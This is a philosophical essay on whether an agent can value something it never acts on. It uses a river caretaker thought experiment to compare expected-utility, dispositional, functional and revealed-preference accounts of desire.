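# Can an agent have goals if it never acts on what it says it values?

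## The agent that says it values something and does nothing

People explain one another's behaviour by attributing desires and goals, as when they say that Nora fills the kettle because she wants tea. Philosophers of mind, economists and moral philosophers have built theories on such explanations, but they disagree about how closely wanting, valuing and acting are connected. Some theories hold that a desire is just a tendency to act. Others hold that desires usually cause action but don't have to, so an agent could want something all its life and never act on it.

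Suppose a caretaker looks after a stretch of river and says she values a clean river. On any day, she could open a sluice near her house. This would take one minute and raise the chance of a clean river from 0.2 to 0.7, but she never does it. Suppose also that she is sincere, since there is little to explain if she is lying.

As told so far, the story fits several very different people.

- The locked-in caretaker cannot get to the sluice. Somebody has locked her door, and she has no key.
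- The mistaken caretaker can get to it but believes that the gate is broken, so that turning the wheel would achieve nothing.
- The divided caretaker knows that the sluice works. She also knows that the water would run into her brother's field, and she wants a dry field more than she wants a clean river.
- The unmoved caretaker can reach the sluice, knows how to work it, and has no other aim that opening it would set back. She stays where she is.

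Two other caretakers would look the same to someone watching from the riverbank. The patient caretaker keeps the sluice shut because that is the best way to clean the river. Silt is settling behind the gate, and if nobody disturbs it, the river has a 0.9 chance of running clean. The contented caretaker's river is already clean and will stay clean whatever she does.

### Why only the unmoved caretaker is a hard case

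Some simple arithmetic separates these people. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes an ideal decision-maker with four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of available actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a function that gives the probability of each outcome if the agent takes a given action. To score an action, the decision-maker multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility:

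EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

The decision-maker takes the action with the highest expected utility. In the essay's example, a sister with pneumonia has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. If her survival counts as 1 and her death as 0, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, so the decision-maker gives her the penicillin.

Suppose a clean river is worth 1 to the caretaker and a dirty one 0. The minute's effort subtracts 0.01, and for the divided caretaker the flooded field subtracts 0.6. These utilities are invented, and their exact values don't matter. Given her own beliefs, each woman then faces the following choice.

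| Caretaker | Expected utility of opening | Expected utility of leaving it shut | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-in | not available | 0.20 | leave it |
| Mistaken | 0.19 | 0.20 | leave it |
| Divided | 0.09 | 0.20 | leave it |
| Patient | 0.69 | 0.90 | leave it |
| Contented | 0.99 | 1.00 | leave it |
| Unmoved | 0.69 | 0.20 | open it |

Everyone except the unmoved caretaker does what the calculation recommends, so their inaction is no evidence against their wanting a clean river. It is easy to name what would get each of them to the sluice. The locked-in caretaker would go if the door were unlocked, and the mistaken caretaker would go if she were shown that the gate works. The mistaken caretaker is like a shopper in the same essay who has picked up the car keys to go and buy chocolate when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's supply. The shopper puts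 the keys down but wants chocolate as much as before.

Theories that tie desire closely to action already allow for people who don't act on what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Janet, who wants a yellow mango but does nothing to get one. She may want something else more, be asleep, or be unable to do what she would otherwise do. In a passage quoted in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe similarly allows that a man may form an intention and do nothing to carry it out, because something prevents him or he changes his mind. Neither explanation fits the unmoved caretaker, because nothing prevents her from acting and she would say again tomorrow that she values a clean river.

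She may be lazy, which would make her a divided caretaker whose competing aim is her own comfort. Opening the sluice adds 0.5 to the chance of a clean river, so laziness explains her inaction only if avoiding a minute's effort matters to her more than half as much as having a clean river rather than a dirty one. If it does, she has misled people about how much the river matters to her, and her inaction is no longer puzzling. But her failure to get up can't be the only evidence that she minds the effort that much, because any inaction could be explained the same way.

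It also matters that she never opens the sluice, since one idle morning would show very little. A desire's hold on action varies with mood and tiredness even when the desire itself does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who wants a child to do well and is readier to act on it when wide awake than when sleepy. Many desires are also inactive most of the time. Philosophers call a desire "standing" while it is inactive and "occurrent" while it is having some effect. A man may want new skates for three months and think of them only now and then. The unmoved caretaker could have a standing desire, but one would expect it to become occurrent at some point, most of all when she walks past the sluice.

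### The terms

A desire is a state of wanting something to be the case. It usually comes with several signs. If Nora wants tea, she will tend to make some, but she will also find the thought of it pleasant, feel the lack of it, keep thinking about it and judge that tea would be good. The unmoved caretaker can have all of these signs except the first. She may be glad when the water runs clear, wince at the scum, and read every report on the river. The definition has to leave open whether that is enough for a desire, because that is the point in dispute.

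Valuing something means holding it to be good or worth caring about, which may or may not include desiring it. A goal, which is narrower than either, is an outcome that a system selects its actions to bring about. By that definition, a clean river is not a goal of the unmoved caretaker, at least where the sluice is concerned, because she selects no action to bring it about. She could still desire or value it.

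A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never arise. *Finkish Dispositions*, by the philosopher David Lewis, gives the examples of a fragile thing, which would break if struck, and an irascible man, who would get angry if provoked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. A glass in thick packing material would survive a knock, but most philosophers would still call it fragile. Similarly, the locked-in caretaker can have a disposition to act even though the door prevents her from acting on it.

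A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for every situation it may meet. The locked-in caretaker and the unmoved caretaker have both left the sluice shut day after day, so an observer who sees only what the two women have done so far cannot tell them apart. Their policies differ in what each woman does when the door is open, since the locked-in caretaker goes to the sluice and the unmoved one stays.

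Thinking in policies also helps explain the case of a caretaker who is waiting for the right day. Suppose that opening the sluice on Friday, when the river is high, would give a 0.9 chance of a clean river. From Monday to Thursday she behaves exactly like the unmoved caretaker, but she does so for the sake of the river. Her waiting is valuable because it leads to opening the sluice on Friday. If on Friday she finds a reason to wait for the next high water, and keeps doing this forever, her actual policy leaves the chance of a clean river at 0.2, however sensible each postponement looked.

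A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, or to whole histories of what happens, with higher numbers for the preferred ones. A ranking alone is not enough when results are uncertain. The divided caretaker ranks a clean river above a dirty one and a dry field above a wet one, but this doesn't settle whether an extra 0.5 chance of a clean river is worth losing the dry field. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* also warns against confusing utility, which belongs to outcomes, with expected utility, which belongs to actions. When the caretaker says what she values, she is talking about an outcome. For that value to determine what she does with the sluice, she also needs a belief about what the sluice does, and she must perform the action that scores best.

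### Two senses of "consequentialism"

Writers on agents often call a system that works this way a "consequentialist", which causes confusion because moral philosophers use the word for something else.

Consequentialism is an ethical theory whose most prominent form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, holds that whether an act is morally right depends only on consequences, either of the act itself or of something related to it, such as a general rule. If opening the sluice would do more good than anything else the caretaker could do with that minute, then under the version called act consequentialism she acts wrongly each time she leaves it shut, regardless of how she thinks. The theory doesn't require people to calculate outcomes. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should recommend a way of making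 moral decisions in which rules dominate.

The other sense concerns how an agent chooses. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on advanced AI safety, defines it as selecting policies by their predicted consequences. A traveller goes to the airport because she predicts that this will get her to Oxford tomorrow, even if she dislikes airports. A chess program that searches far ahead is a consequentialist in this sense, within the narrow domain of chess, though it has no moral theory. An agent that chose actions for the misery they would cause would also be one.

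Arbital breaks this kind of choice into three pieces of thinking and a final step. The agent must be able to predict the outcomes of different actions or policies, have a way to rank those outcomes, and search for actions that it predicts will lead to the high-ranking ones. Then, though this may seem obvious, it must output those actions.

The unmoved caretaker shows why Arbital's list needs to include action. She correctly predicts that the sluice would raise the chance of a clean river to 0.7, and she prefers a clean river to a dirty one. The search is trivial, since the sluice is in front of her house. But she does nothing, so by that list she is not a consequentialist agent about the river, although she may well be one about other things, such as her breakfast.

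Arbital also describes systems with the opposite gap, which it calls pseudoconsequentialist. A program that has learned to play the video game Pong may have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle. It may just repeat whatever won last time, which still works as long as the game stays the same. Unlike the caretaker, which predicts a result but does not act, the program acts as if pursuing a result it does not predict. Someone who judges goals by behaviour will find the Pong program a better candidate for having a goal than the caretaker, while someone who judges by what an agent represents and prefers will be inclined to say the reverse.

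### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement about the unmoved caretaker comes down to four statements, each of which has something going for it:

- She values a clean river.
- Nobody values a thing without desiring it.
- Nobody desires a thing without some tendency to act for it.
- She has no tendency to act for a clean river.

They cannot all be true, and a theory of desire or valuing can be sorted by which of them it gives up.

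Philosophers disagree about whether desire requires a tendency to act. Anscombe wrote in *Intention* (1957) that the "primitive sign of wanting" is trying to get the thing wanted. The action-based theory, which is the most widely held account of desire according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that to desire something is just to be disposed to act to get it. Anyone who accepts this theory must conclude that the caretaker who is not moved to act does not want a clean river, whatever she feels when she looks at the water. Anscombe may not have meant her remark to cover such cases. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, reads her as dealing only with desire that leads to action and setting aside "fruitless yearnings". Other philosophers think the essence of desire is pleasure, the appearance of goodness or attention, and on their accounts the caretaker may want a clean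 river very much.

A separate question is whether valuing requires desire. Many people have the intuition that judging something good is enough to move a person towards it. The thought that I ought to go to the parents' meeting, for example, can get me there. The philosopher Graham Oddie, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that someone can coherently believe a course of action is best and have no desire to take it, though he finds a tension in that state. If he is right, the caretaker can be telling the truth about what she values even if the action-based theory of desire is true. If valuing requires desire, and desire requires a tendency to act, she is wrong about her own mind. Anscombe raised a related doubt about whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying so. Her example is a man who pumps water he knows is poisoned into a house and says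 that he was only doing his job.

An observer can model the caretaker with a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which the sluice stays shut and 0 to all the others. Under that function, the unmoved caretaker chooses perfectly every day, and her goal is a closed sluice. The worry is that this kind of model attributes nothing to her, because if she had opened the sluice every morning, the observer could have swapped the 1s and the 0s and fitted her just as well. Moral philosophers have met the same difficulty with their own sense of consequentialism. Some argue that any plausible moral theory can be rewritten as a consequentialist one, and if so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling a theory consequentialist means little.

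## Desire as a pattern of dispositions

The case against the unmoved caretaker rests on the claim that anyone who desires something has some tendency to act for it. In *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) call this the main dogma about desire and want readers to question it. Defenders of the claim can begin with Anscombe's remark that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get. The remark identifies a sign of wanting but doesn't define it, so turning it into a theory takes several steps.

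### From trying to a tendency to try

If wanting something is just trying to get it, then the locked-in caretaker wants a clean river while she is pushing at the door and stops wanting it when she sits down to rest. On this view, the mistaken and divided caretakers don't want a clean river at all, and Janet doesn't want a mango while she is doing nothing to get one.

The action-based theory avoids this by requiring only a disposition to bring the thing about. But this simple version has two problems. First, a woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she doesn't want to stutter. Second, the theory defines desire only by what a person's actions would achieve, when what she thinks they would achieve seems to matter more. Suppose the mistaken caretaker has given up on the sluice and rakes the riverbed every day because she believes that raking cleans it, when in fact it stirs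 up the mud. She is disposed to make the river dirty, so the simple theory implies that she wants a dirty river.

The usual remedy is to include the person's beliefs in the definition. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Michael Smith has defended a similar account in several works, beginning with *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). If raking cleaned rivers, as the caretaker believes, her raking would produce a clean one, so on this definition she does want the clean river she says she wants. The stutterer no longer counts as wanting to stutter, because she doesn't do it in the belief that it will get her anything.

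Pineda-Oliva adds two qualifications. Only beliefs about how to get the desired thing matter, so a person can desire tea while holding a false belief about the capital of Peru. Perceptions or memories can also take the place of beliefs, so a dog can want a bone.

On this belief-based theory, a desire for a clean river is much broader than a disposition to open a sluice. Janet's desire for a mango disposes her to go to the fridge, go to the shop, ask a friend, or do whatever else she thinks will get her one. The caretaker could likewise write to the water company or ask a neighbour to turn the wheel. If she would do any of these things, she wants a clean river, and her inaction is specific to sluices. She lacks the desire only if she takes none of the actions she thinks would get her a clean river, so from here on the unmoved caretaker takes none of them.

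### Why the tendency might be essential

Desires usually come with a tendency to act. A stronger claim is that this tendency is what makes them desires. The best-known argument for the stronger claim starts from the difference between believing and wanting. If the caretaker believes that the river is clean and then sees scum on it, her belief is wrong and should change. If she wants the river to be clean and sees scum, nothing is wrong with her desire, and the river would have to change. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit" because a belief should fit the world, while the world should fit a desire.

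Smith tried to explain the difference between belief and desire by what each state does. A belief that the river is clean tends to disappear when a person perceives that it isn't, whereas a desire that the river be clean tends to survive that perception and disposes her to clean it.

Without the disposition to clean the river, the caretaker has only a thought of a clean river that persists when she sees a dirty one, and a daydream can do that too. Anyone who thinks the unmoved caretaker has a desire therefore has to say how it differs from a daydream. This challenges that view without refuting it, because the difference might be that she winces at the scum and a daydreamer doesn't.

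Smith's definition has problems too. A stubborn person's belief may survive plenty of contrary evidence, and a fair-weather supporter may stop wanting the title as soon as the team starts losing. Pineda-Oliva notes that critics have severely attacked the idea of direction of fit, and he doesn't rest his case on it. The science of emotion also suggests that desire has more than one part. *Pleasure and Desire*, a post by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, separates an urge to act, which leads to action unless something inhibits it, from a "valence" component, which is roughly how good or bad a prospect feels. Carruthers thinks that only the urge has the direction of fit that philosophers assign to desire, but that the valence component is what figures directly in decisions. If the two can occur separately, the caretaker might have the valence without the urge, and it isn't obvious that only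 the urge should be called "desire".

Pineda-Oliva prefers an argument from how desires end. Suppose an employee wants to talk to her boss about a raise. Once she has done so, she no longer wants to, but she still thinks the conversation was a good idea. Her desire therefore can't just have been a matter of the conversation seeming good to her. If the desire was a disposition to bring the conversation about, it ended because people aren't disposed to bring about what they believe has already happened.

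Some desires seem to outlast their satisfaction, such as the desire for a long and healthy life. Pineda-Oliva answers that a person who has been healthy so far has only part of what she wants. This answer fits the contented caretaker well. Her river is clean, so she has nothing left to bring about today, but she may still want it to stay clean, and that desire is not yet satisfied.

The argument shows fairly well that wanting is more than approving, but it is less clear that the extra ingredient has to be a tendency to act. The philosopher Daniel Friedrich holds that desire has a distinctive feeling of needing the thing, and people don't usually feel a need for what they already have. Pineda-Oliva concedes that this account looks promising, but objects that a person can want to visit Canada while asleep, when she feels nothing. Friedrich could reply that a sleeper is still disposed to have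 the feeling. Pineda-Oliva thinks this reply gives up the claim that the feeling is essential to desire. But it would let a desire be a disposition without being a disposition to act, so the unmoved caretaker could still have one.

### How a disposition can exist and never show

If desires are dispositions, the locked-in and divided caretakers need to have a disposition that they never display. The simplest account of dispositions makes this hard to understand:

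x is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if x would do M if C were the case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions describes a counterexample from the philosopher C. B. Martin. A device is attached to a live electrical wire and makes the wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is live now, so it is disposed to conduct electricity when touched, but it would not conduct if a conductor touched it. Philosophers call such a device a "fink". A "mask" leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking.

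Lewis proposed that a thing has a disposition if it has some internal property which, if it lasted long enough, would combine with the trigger to cause the response. This account handles the wire, whose internal structure would carry a current if the device left it alone. The glass is a harder case because it keeps its structure throughout and still doesn't break.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman suggest counting cases instead. A glass is disposed to break if it would break in a suitable proportion of the situations in which something strikes it. The packed glass counts as disposed to break because it is unpacked in most of those situations. For each caretaker, we can imagine many possible mornings, with different weather, moods and doors. The locked-in caretaker goes to the sluice on a good share of them, and the unmoved caretaker on hardly any. This account allows dispositions to come in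 degrees, which is an advantage, but there are infinitely many possible mornings, and nobody has a clear way to say what share of them counts.

Only another desire keeps the divided caretaker from acting on her wish for a clean river. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and dispositions*, argues that a person who wants coffee for the taste, but also wants to refrain because she needs to sleep, has two conflicting behavioural dispositions. Ashwell therefore rejects the kind of view on which the caretaker is disposed only to keep the field dry, and her wish for a clean river contributes nothing to how she is disposed to behave. Her later paper, *Conflicts of Desire*, appeals to the experience of being torn, in which desires seem to push against each other like forces until one overpowers the other.

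The arithmetic from the previous section gives some support to this picture. The divided caretaker leaves the sluice shut, but she would open it if she counted the flooded field as a loss of less than 0.49 instead of 0.6. Her wish for a clean river therefore affects what she would do, even though she never acts on it. The unmoved caretaker already counts the flooded field as a loss of zero, and she still stays at home.

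### When "she would act if conditions were right" becomes empty

Appealing to masks and competing desires may seem to make the theory too easy to defend. If someone has a desire whenever she would act under the right conditions, a defender can always explain her failure to act by saying the conditions weren't right. Critics have made the same complaint about dispositions in general. Most philosophers add an "all else being equal" clause to the definition of fragility. But unless somebody specifies what the clause covers, the definition may be empty, because any case in which a fragile thing is struck and doesn't break can be counted as an exception.

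Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, points out that without some limit on what can trigger a disposition, he could claim to have a disposition to create universes, which he would display if he were transformed into a suitably powerful deity. Galen Strawson, who imagined "Weather Watchers" with desires about the weather but no disposition to act, proposed one limit, which is that the triggering conditions can't include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise a pile of the right chemicals would count as disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, because they would do so if something first arranged them into a person.

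Milligan thinks this is not enough. Gandhi might have committed murder if he had come to believe it was desirable, but it would be absurd to conclude that he had a murderous disposition. The conditions therefore can't include a change in what the person finds desirable. Milligan also excludes changes in the person's beliefs about which acts would bring about a desired outcome. Someone who would act only after such a change has, at most, a disposition to acquire a disposition.

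The rule about values excludes the easiest defence of the unmoved caretaker, which is that she would open the sluice if she cared about the river more. That describes someone she might become, so it is no evidence of what she wants now.

The rule about beliefs makes the mistaken caretaker a difficult case, because she would go to the sluice only after learning that the gate works. Milligan would say that at present she has no disposition to open it. He may be right, but the belief-based theory doesn't require a disposition to open this particular gate. It requires a general disposition to do what she thinks will help, and she already has that, which is why she is raking the mud. If she learned that the gate works, the same disposition would lead her to open it. Milligan needs the stricter rule because he wants to show that people can have desires with no disposition to act on them, such as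 a desire that the universe have a certain basic constitution.

A reasonable standard is that a defender must identify the obstacle without relying on the fact that the person did nothing, and that it must be possible, at least in principle, to remove the obstacle and see whether the person then acts. The door, the false belief and the brother's field all meet this standard, but "something must be stopping her" doesn't, because the only evidence for it is that she did nothing.

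It is hard to say whether the obstacle could be inside her. Suppose the unmoved caretaker is depressed, and a doctor can establish this without knowing anything about the sluice. Her depression might keep her desire from showing, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. The philosopher Sungho Choi would reject the comparison, because he holds that a thing isn't fragile if its own internal structure would stop it breaking when struck. Ashwell (2010) replies that anyone who accepts finks and masks at all should accept internal ones. If Ashwell is right, the caretaker may have the disposition and be unable to display it, whereas on Choi's view she lacks it, whatever the cause.

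Treating the depression wouldn't settle whether the caretaker had the disposition while she was depressed. If she recovered and walked to the sluice, Ashwell's side could say that the treatment had unmasked her disposition, and Choi's side that it had given her a new one.

Federico Lauria imagines a more radical case, in which a depressed Romeo strongly wants Juliet to fare well, has no competing desire and believes that he can help her. His depression has damaged the system that produces motivation, so he has no disposition to help her, not even a masked one. Pineda-Oliva finds it "highly doubtful" that this is conceivable, but gives little argument against the case itself and mostly objects that a theory which separates desires from motivations is needlessly complicated. That may be a good reason to prefer a simpler theory, but it won't persuade someone who thinks she has met a person in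 Romeo's condition.

### Whether the theory lets in too much

The theory might deny desires to people who have them, but most of the objections that Pineda-Oliva finds compelling are that it attributes desires to people who lack them. Dennis Stampe describes a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault. The belief unnerves him so much that he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, so on the belief-based theory he wants one, which he plainly doesn't.

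Ruth Millikan and David Papineau have a version that avoids this problem. They take a desire to be a state whose function is to produce action, as a heart's function is to pump blood. A belief about double faults doesn't have the function of causing them, so the tennis player's belief isn't a desire.

This version also changes the verdict on the unmoved caretaker, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it, as a stopped heart does. The caretaker could have a real desire that never disposes her to act, provided that her state belongs to a kind whose function is to produce action. Her behaviour doesn't show whether it does. On Millikan's view, a function is biological and depends on the history of states like hers, so we would have to know whether her feeling for the river is a defective instance of the state that moves other people to act, or a different kind of state. Although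 the function theory is action-based, it doesn't support the claim that an agent with no tendency to act has no desire.

| Does she want a clean river? | Wanting is trying | Wanting is a disposition to bring it about | Wanting is a disposition to do what she believes will work | Wanting is a state with the function of producing action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-in | Only while she struggles with the door | Yes, but the door masks it | Yes, but the door masks it | Yes |
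| Mistaken | No, unless raking counts | No, if her efforts make it dirtier | Yes | Yes |
| Divided | No | Yes, but the field outweighs it | Yes, but the field outweighs it | Yes |
| Unmoved | No | No, unless an internal mask is possible | No, unless an internal mask is possible | Possibly |

Warren Quinn's radio case is harder to answer. Quinn imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, though not in order to hear anything. He argues that this state gives him no reason to turn radios on. Critics of the action-based theory conclude that a disposition to act isn't enough for a desire.

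Pineda-Oliva accepts that the radio man wants to turn radios on. He says people do some things for their own sake, such as following a bird's flight with their eyes, and we readily explain this by saying they want to. The radio case looks strange only because the action has no further purpose. In his variant, a demon gives a man a disposition to be in noisy places. The man turns on radios, opens windows to let in the traffic noise and starts singing, and most of us would say he wants noise.

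The variant is convincing, but perhaps because the man who wants noise finds different means to the same end. Quinn describes his man only as switching on a radio when he sees that it is silent. That is close to Pineda-Oliva's account of a habit, in which a specific stimulus always triggers the same stereotyped behaviour. His example is pacing up and down when he answers the phone, and he says that habits are not desires. It would therefore help to know what the radio man does when the radio is on a high shelf. If he fetches a ladder, he is more like the man who wants noise, but if he just keeps reaching for it, he is more like the man pacing by the phone.

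Graham Oddie extends the example by supposing that the radio man says he detests turning radios on. Pineda-Oliva compares him to a drug addict who says she hates the drug while taking it. She wants the drug, but she also wants not to want it. The unmoved caretaker may have the reverse conflict. When she says that she values a clean river, she may be expressing a wish that she wanted one. On an action-based theory, even that wish requires some tendency to act. We would expect her to do something about her indifference, such as asking a friend to nag her or going to look at the dead fish. If she does nothing of the kind, the theory implies that she doesn't even want to want a clean river.

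Another objection is that judging something good may also move people to act. John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon, among others, hold that such judgements are different from desires. If they are right, neither a disposition to act nor the function of producing action is enough to distinguish desires from such judgements. A defender of the theory can deny that a judgement of goodness moves anyone by itself. Alternatively, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she can concede the point and add other elements to the theory, such as a disposition to feel pleasure.

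### Schwitzgebel's wider pattern

In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2012) argues that to have an attitude is mainly to match, closely enough, a pattern of dispositions that ordinary people would recognise as typical of it. He sums this up as "to live a certain way". The pattern includes behaviour, feelings and thoughts, which all count equally.

He applies this to desire in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024), using his wish that his daughter do well at school. He is disposed to encourage her and to leave her alone while she does homework. He is also disposed to feel pleased when she succeeds and anxious when she isn't working, to make certain plans, and to reject desires that don't fit, such as a desire for her to drop out and pursue a career in fashion. On his view, having the desire is just having these dispositions. They hold only under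 normal conditions, so he can still have the desire if he doesn't encourage homework while the house is on fire.

Schwitzgebel compares desires with personality traits. Few people are wholly extraverted or wholly introverted, and there may be no good answer as to which a particular person is. Desires can be like that too. A dieter looking at a chocolate cake feels the urge to eat it, tells himself sincerely that he shouldn't, and turns his eyes away. Ashwell would say that he has two conflicting desires, while Schwitzgebel would rather say that he has a mixture of dispositions and only partly matches the pattern for wanting the cake.

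On this theory, the locked-in, mistaken and divided caretakers can all want a clean river in the full sense, because each has an excuse for leaving the sluice shut. The unmoved caretaker has no excuse, so her inaction counts against the claim that she wants one. How much it counts depends on her other dispositions, and the story is compatible with at least two different sets of them.

One caretaker has all the usual signs of wanting a clean river except the tendency to act. Schwitzgebel would probably call her an in-between case, like his example of Alfred, who owes much of his career to an older colleague. Alfred sincerely tells his spouse that he is grateful, and sometimes feels it, but at other times he resents the connection and wishes he had risen alone. Schwitzgebel says the right answer to whether Alfred is grateful is "kind of", and the same answer fits the question of whether the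 caretaker wants a clean river.

The other woman has only a warm feeling when she says that she values the river. The feeling is sincere, but the scum doesn't trouble her, and an hour later she has forgotten the subject. Schwitzgebel calls a feeling like this, cut off from the other dispositions, a "wraith" of a desire. He compares it to singing to yourself that you are headed to Graceland, which you can do with feeling without going there.

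The theory also makes it hard to defend the caretaker by saying that she values a clean river without wanting one. Schwitzgebel thinks that desiring and valuing are about as different as being brave and being courageous. A former neighbour of his, whom he calls Ethan, owned an expensive new pickup truck and couldn't afford a four-year university. If Ethan generally lives as though the truck matters more than university, it makes little difference whether we say that he wants the truck more, values it more, or believes that it is more important. In an earlier post, *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good* (2012), Schwitzgebel wrote that it takes "an unusual psychological wedge" to separate believing that something would be good from desiring it. The unmoved caretaker may be a case of this. But if her failure to act is evidence against her wanting a clean river, it is also evidence against her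 valuing one, though perhaps weaker evidence, since Schwitzgebel associates valuing more closely with what a person endorses on reflection.

He would not treat her sincerity as decisive. He opposes theories that identify people's attitudes with what they are prepared to endorse, because such theories let a man who treats women as stupid take comfort in his egalitarian principles. When it comes to the attitudes that matter most, he thinks other people generally have more reason to care about our "lived choices" than about what we say. He doesn't rule out attitudes that never show themselves in any way, but he would accept them only in marginal cases.

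One worry is that answering "kind of" avoids the question. Timothy Schroeder, who identifies desires with a learning mechanism in the brain, objects that such messy theories ignore what science can tell us about why the dispositions occur together. If he is right, examining the caretaker's reward system might show that she wants a clean river after all. Schwitzgebel replied in 2012 that no brain study had yet produced more useful categories for what we care about when we describe one another's attitudes. Owens (2014) agrees that the mind should be understood through dispositions, but denies that ascribing a desire to someone means saying that they fit a stereotype.

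A more practical problem is how to weight the parts of the pattern, since Schwitzgebel allows that we may emphasise different ones depending on our interests and values. The caretaker's sister, who wants to know whether the scum upsets the caretaker, may reasonably say that the caretaker wants a clean river, while the people downstream, who need somebody to open the sluice, may just as reasonably say that she doesn't. On Schwitzgebel's view, they need not disagree about anything in the caretaker's mind, since both can know that she will wince at the scum tomorrow and leave the sluice shut.

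## Preference as what choice reveals

The people downstream judge the caretaker by what she does with the sluice, and many economists would say they are right to. These economists hold that preferring one thing to another just means choosing it when both are available. The caretaker who stays in every morning is still making a choice. Staying in was one of her options and she took it, so on this view she preferred it.

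### Samuelson's programme

Older economic theory supposed that people rank outcomes, perhaps by the pleasure each would bring, and explained their choices by that ranking. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts with choice instead, and treats a preference ordering as just a formal way of representing it. The economist Paul Samuelson began this programme with a 1938 paper. According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, he aimed at "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis" because most economists thought utility was unmeasurable. He hoped to get the same results from observable choices.

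Choices reveal a ranking only if they are consistent. In its simplest form, Samuelson's condition is that someone who chooses one option when another is available never chooses the other when the first is available. Suppose the caretaker has a free morning and chooses to stay in when she could also open the sluice or dig the garden. The next day her brother has borrowed the spade, so she can only open the sluice or stay in. If she now opens the sluice, she breaks the condition, because no fixed ranking puts staying in above opening the sluice one day and below it the next.

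This condition misses some inconsistencies. Suppose she faces the three options two at a time. She stays in rather than open the sluice, opens the sluice rather than dig, and digs rather than stay in. She has never reversed a choice between the same two options, but no ranking fits her choices, because each option would have to rank above itself. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger condition, which also rules out circles like this one, yields everything the older theory implied about demand. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices.

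If the caretaker digs rather than stays in, the circle in her preferences is unavoidable. If nobody has yet seen her choose between digging and staying in, an observer can assign 3 to staying in, 2 to the sluice and 1 to digging, and predict that she would rather stay in than dig. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 30, 2 and 1 would work just as well.

The unmoved caretaker passes all these tests because she stays in every time, which is consistent, so nothing about her is odd under the theory. An economist who holds the theory can still agree that the caretaker wants a clean river in the everyday sense. Beck points out that a revealed preference theorist may tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her own mind, as long as she remembers that she uses "prefer" differently at work.

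### How inaction limits what the river can be worth

A man who joins a riot against the government shows that he would rather riot than not. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) warns against concluding that he wants a change of government, since he may only think it dangerous to stay out of it. The caretaker likewise shows that she would rather stay in than open the sluice. Any conclusion about what she wants for the river depends on what she thinks opening the sluice would do and what she would lose by opening it.

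Let v be how much more a clean river is worth to her than a dirty one, and let c be the cost of opening the sluice. We can measure both in minutes of her effort, so that c is 1. Opening the sluice gives a 0.7 chance of a clean river and staying in gives a 0.2 chance:

EU(open) = 0.7v − c

EU(stay in) = 0.2v

Staying in is rational only if 0.2v is at least 0.7v − c. This simplifies to v being at most 2c, which means a clean river is worth no more to her than two minutes of her effort.

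Staying in limits how strong her desire for a clean river can be, but it doesn't show that she has none. Suppose a clean river is worth 90 seconds of her time. Opening the sluice would gain her half of that, or 45 seconds' worth, but would take 60 seconds, so she is right to stay in. If the job took only 30 seconds, she would do it, whereas a woman who cared nothing for the river would still stay in. So far both have behaved identically, and their behavior implies that a clean river is worth at most two minutes to either of them. That is hard to reconcile with a claim by either woman that the river matters a great deal to her.

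In general, the ceiling is the time the action takes divided by the amount it adds to the chance of success. The ceiling falls when the caretaker turns down an easier offer, but not when she turns down the same one every morning. Suppose a neighbour offers to turn the wheel and she need only nod, which takes a second. If she doesn't nod, the ceiling falls to two seconds. The unmoved caretaker takes none of the actions she thinks would help, so the easiest of them sets her ceiling.

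Her inaction looked so strange because the utilities in the first section made a clean river worth a hundred minutes of effort. A revealed preference theorist would say those utilities were wrong, because only her choices could have justified them.

The same inaction supports quite different conclusions when the caretaker's beliefs and the effort involved change. In the table, the divided caretaker counts the flooded field as sixty minutes of effort, as in the first section.

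| Caretaker | What she thinks opening adds to the chance of a clean river | Cost to her, in minutes | What her inaction shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmoved | 0.5 | 1 | v is at most 2 |
| Thinks the gate is as likely broken as not | 0.25 | 1 | v is at most 4 |
| Divided | 0.5 | 61 | v is at most 122 |
| Mistaken or contented | 0 | 1 | nothing about v |
| Patient | −0.2 | 1 | v is at least −5 |
| Locked-in | she has no choice to make | – | nothing about v |

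The patient caretaker's inaction puts a lower limit on how much she values clean water. She could prize the river above everything else and still leave the sluice shut, so an observer can rule out only that she strongly dislikes clean water.

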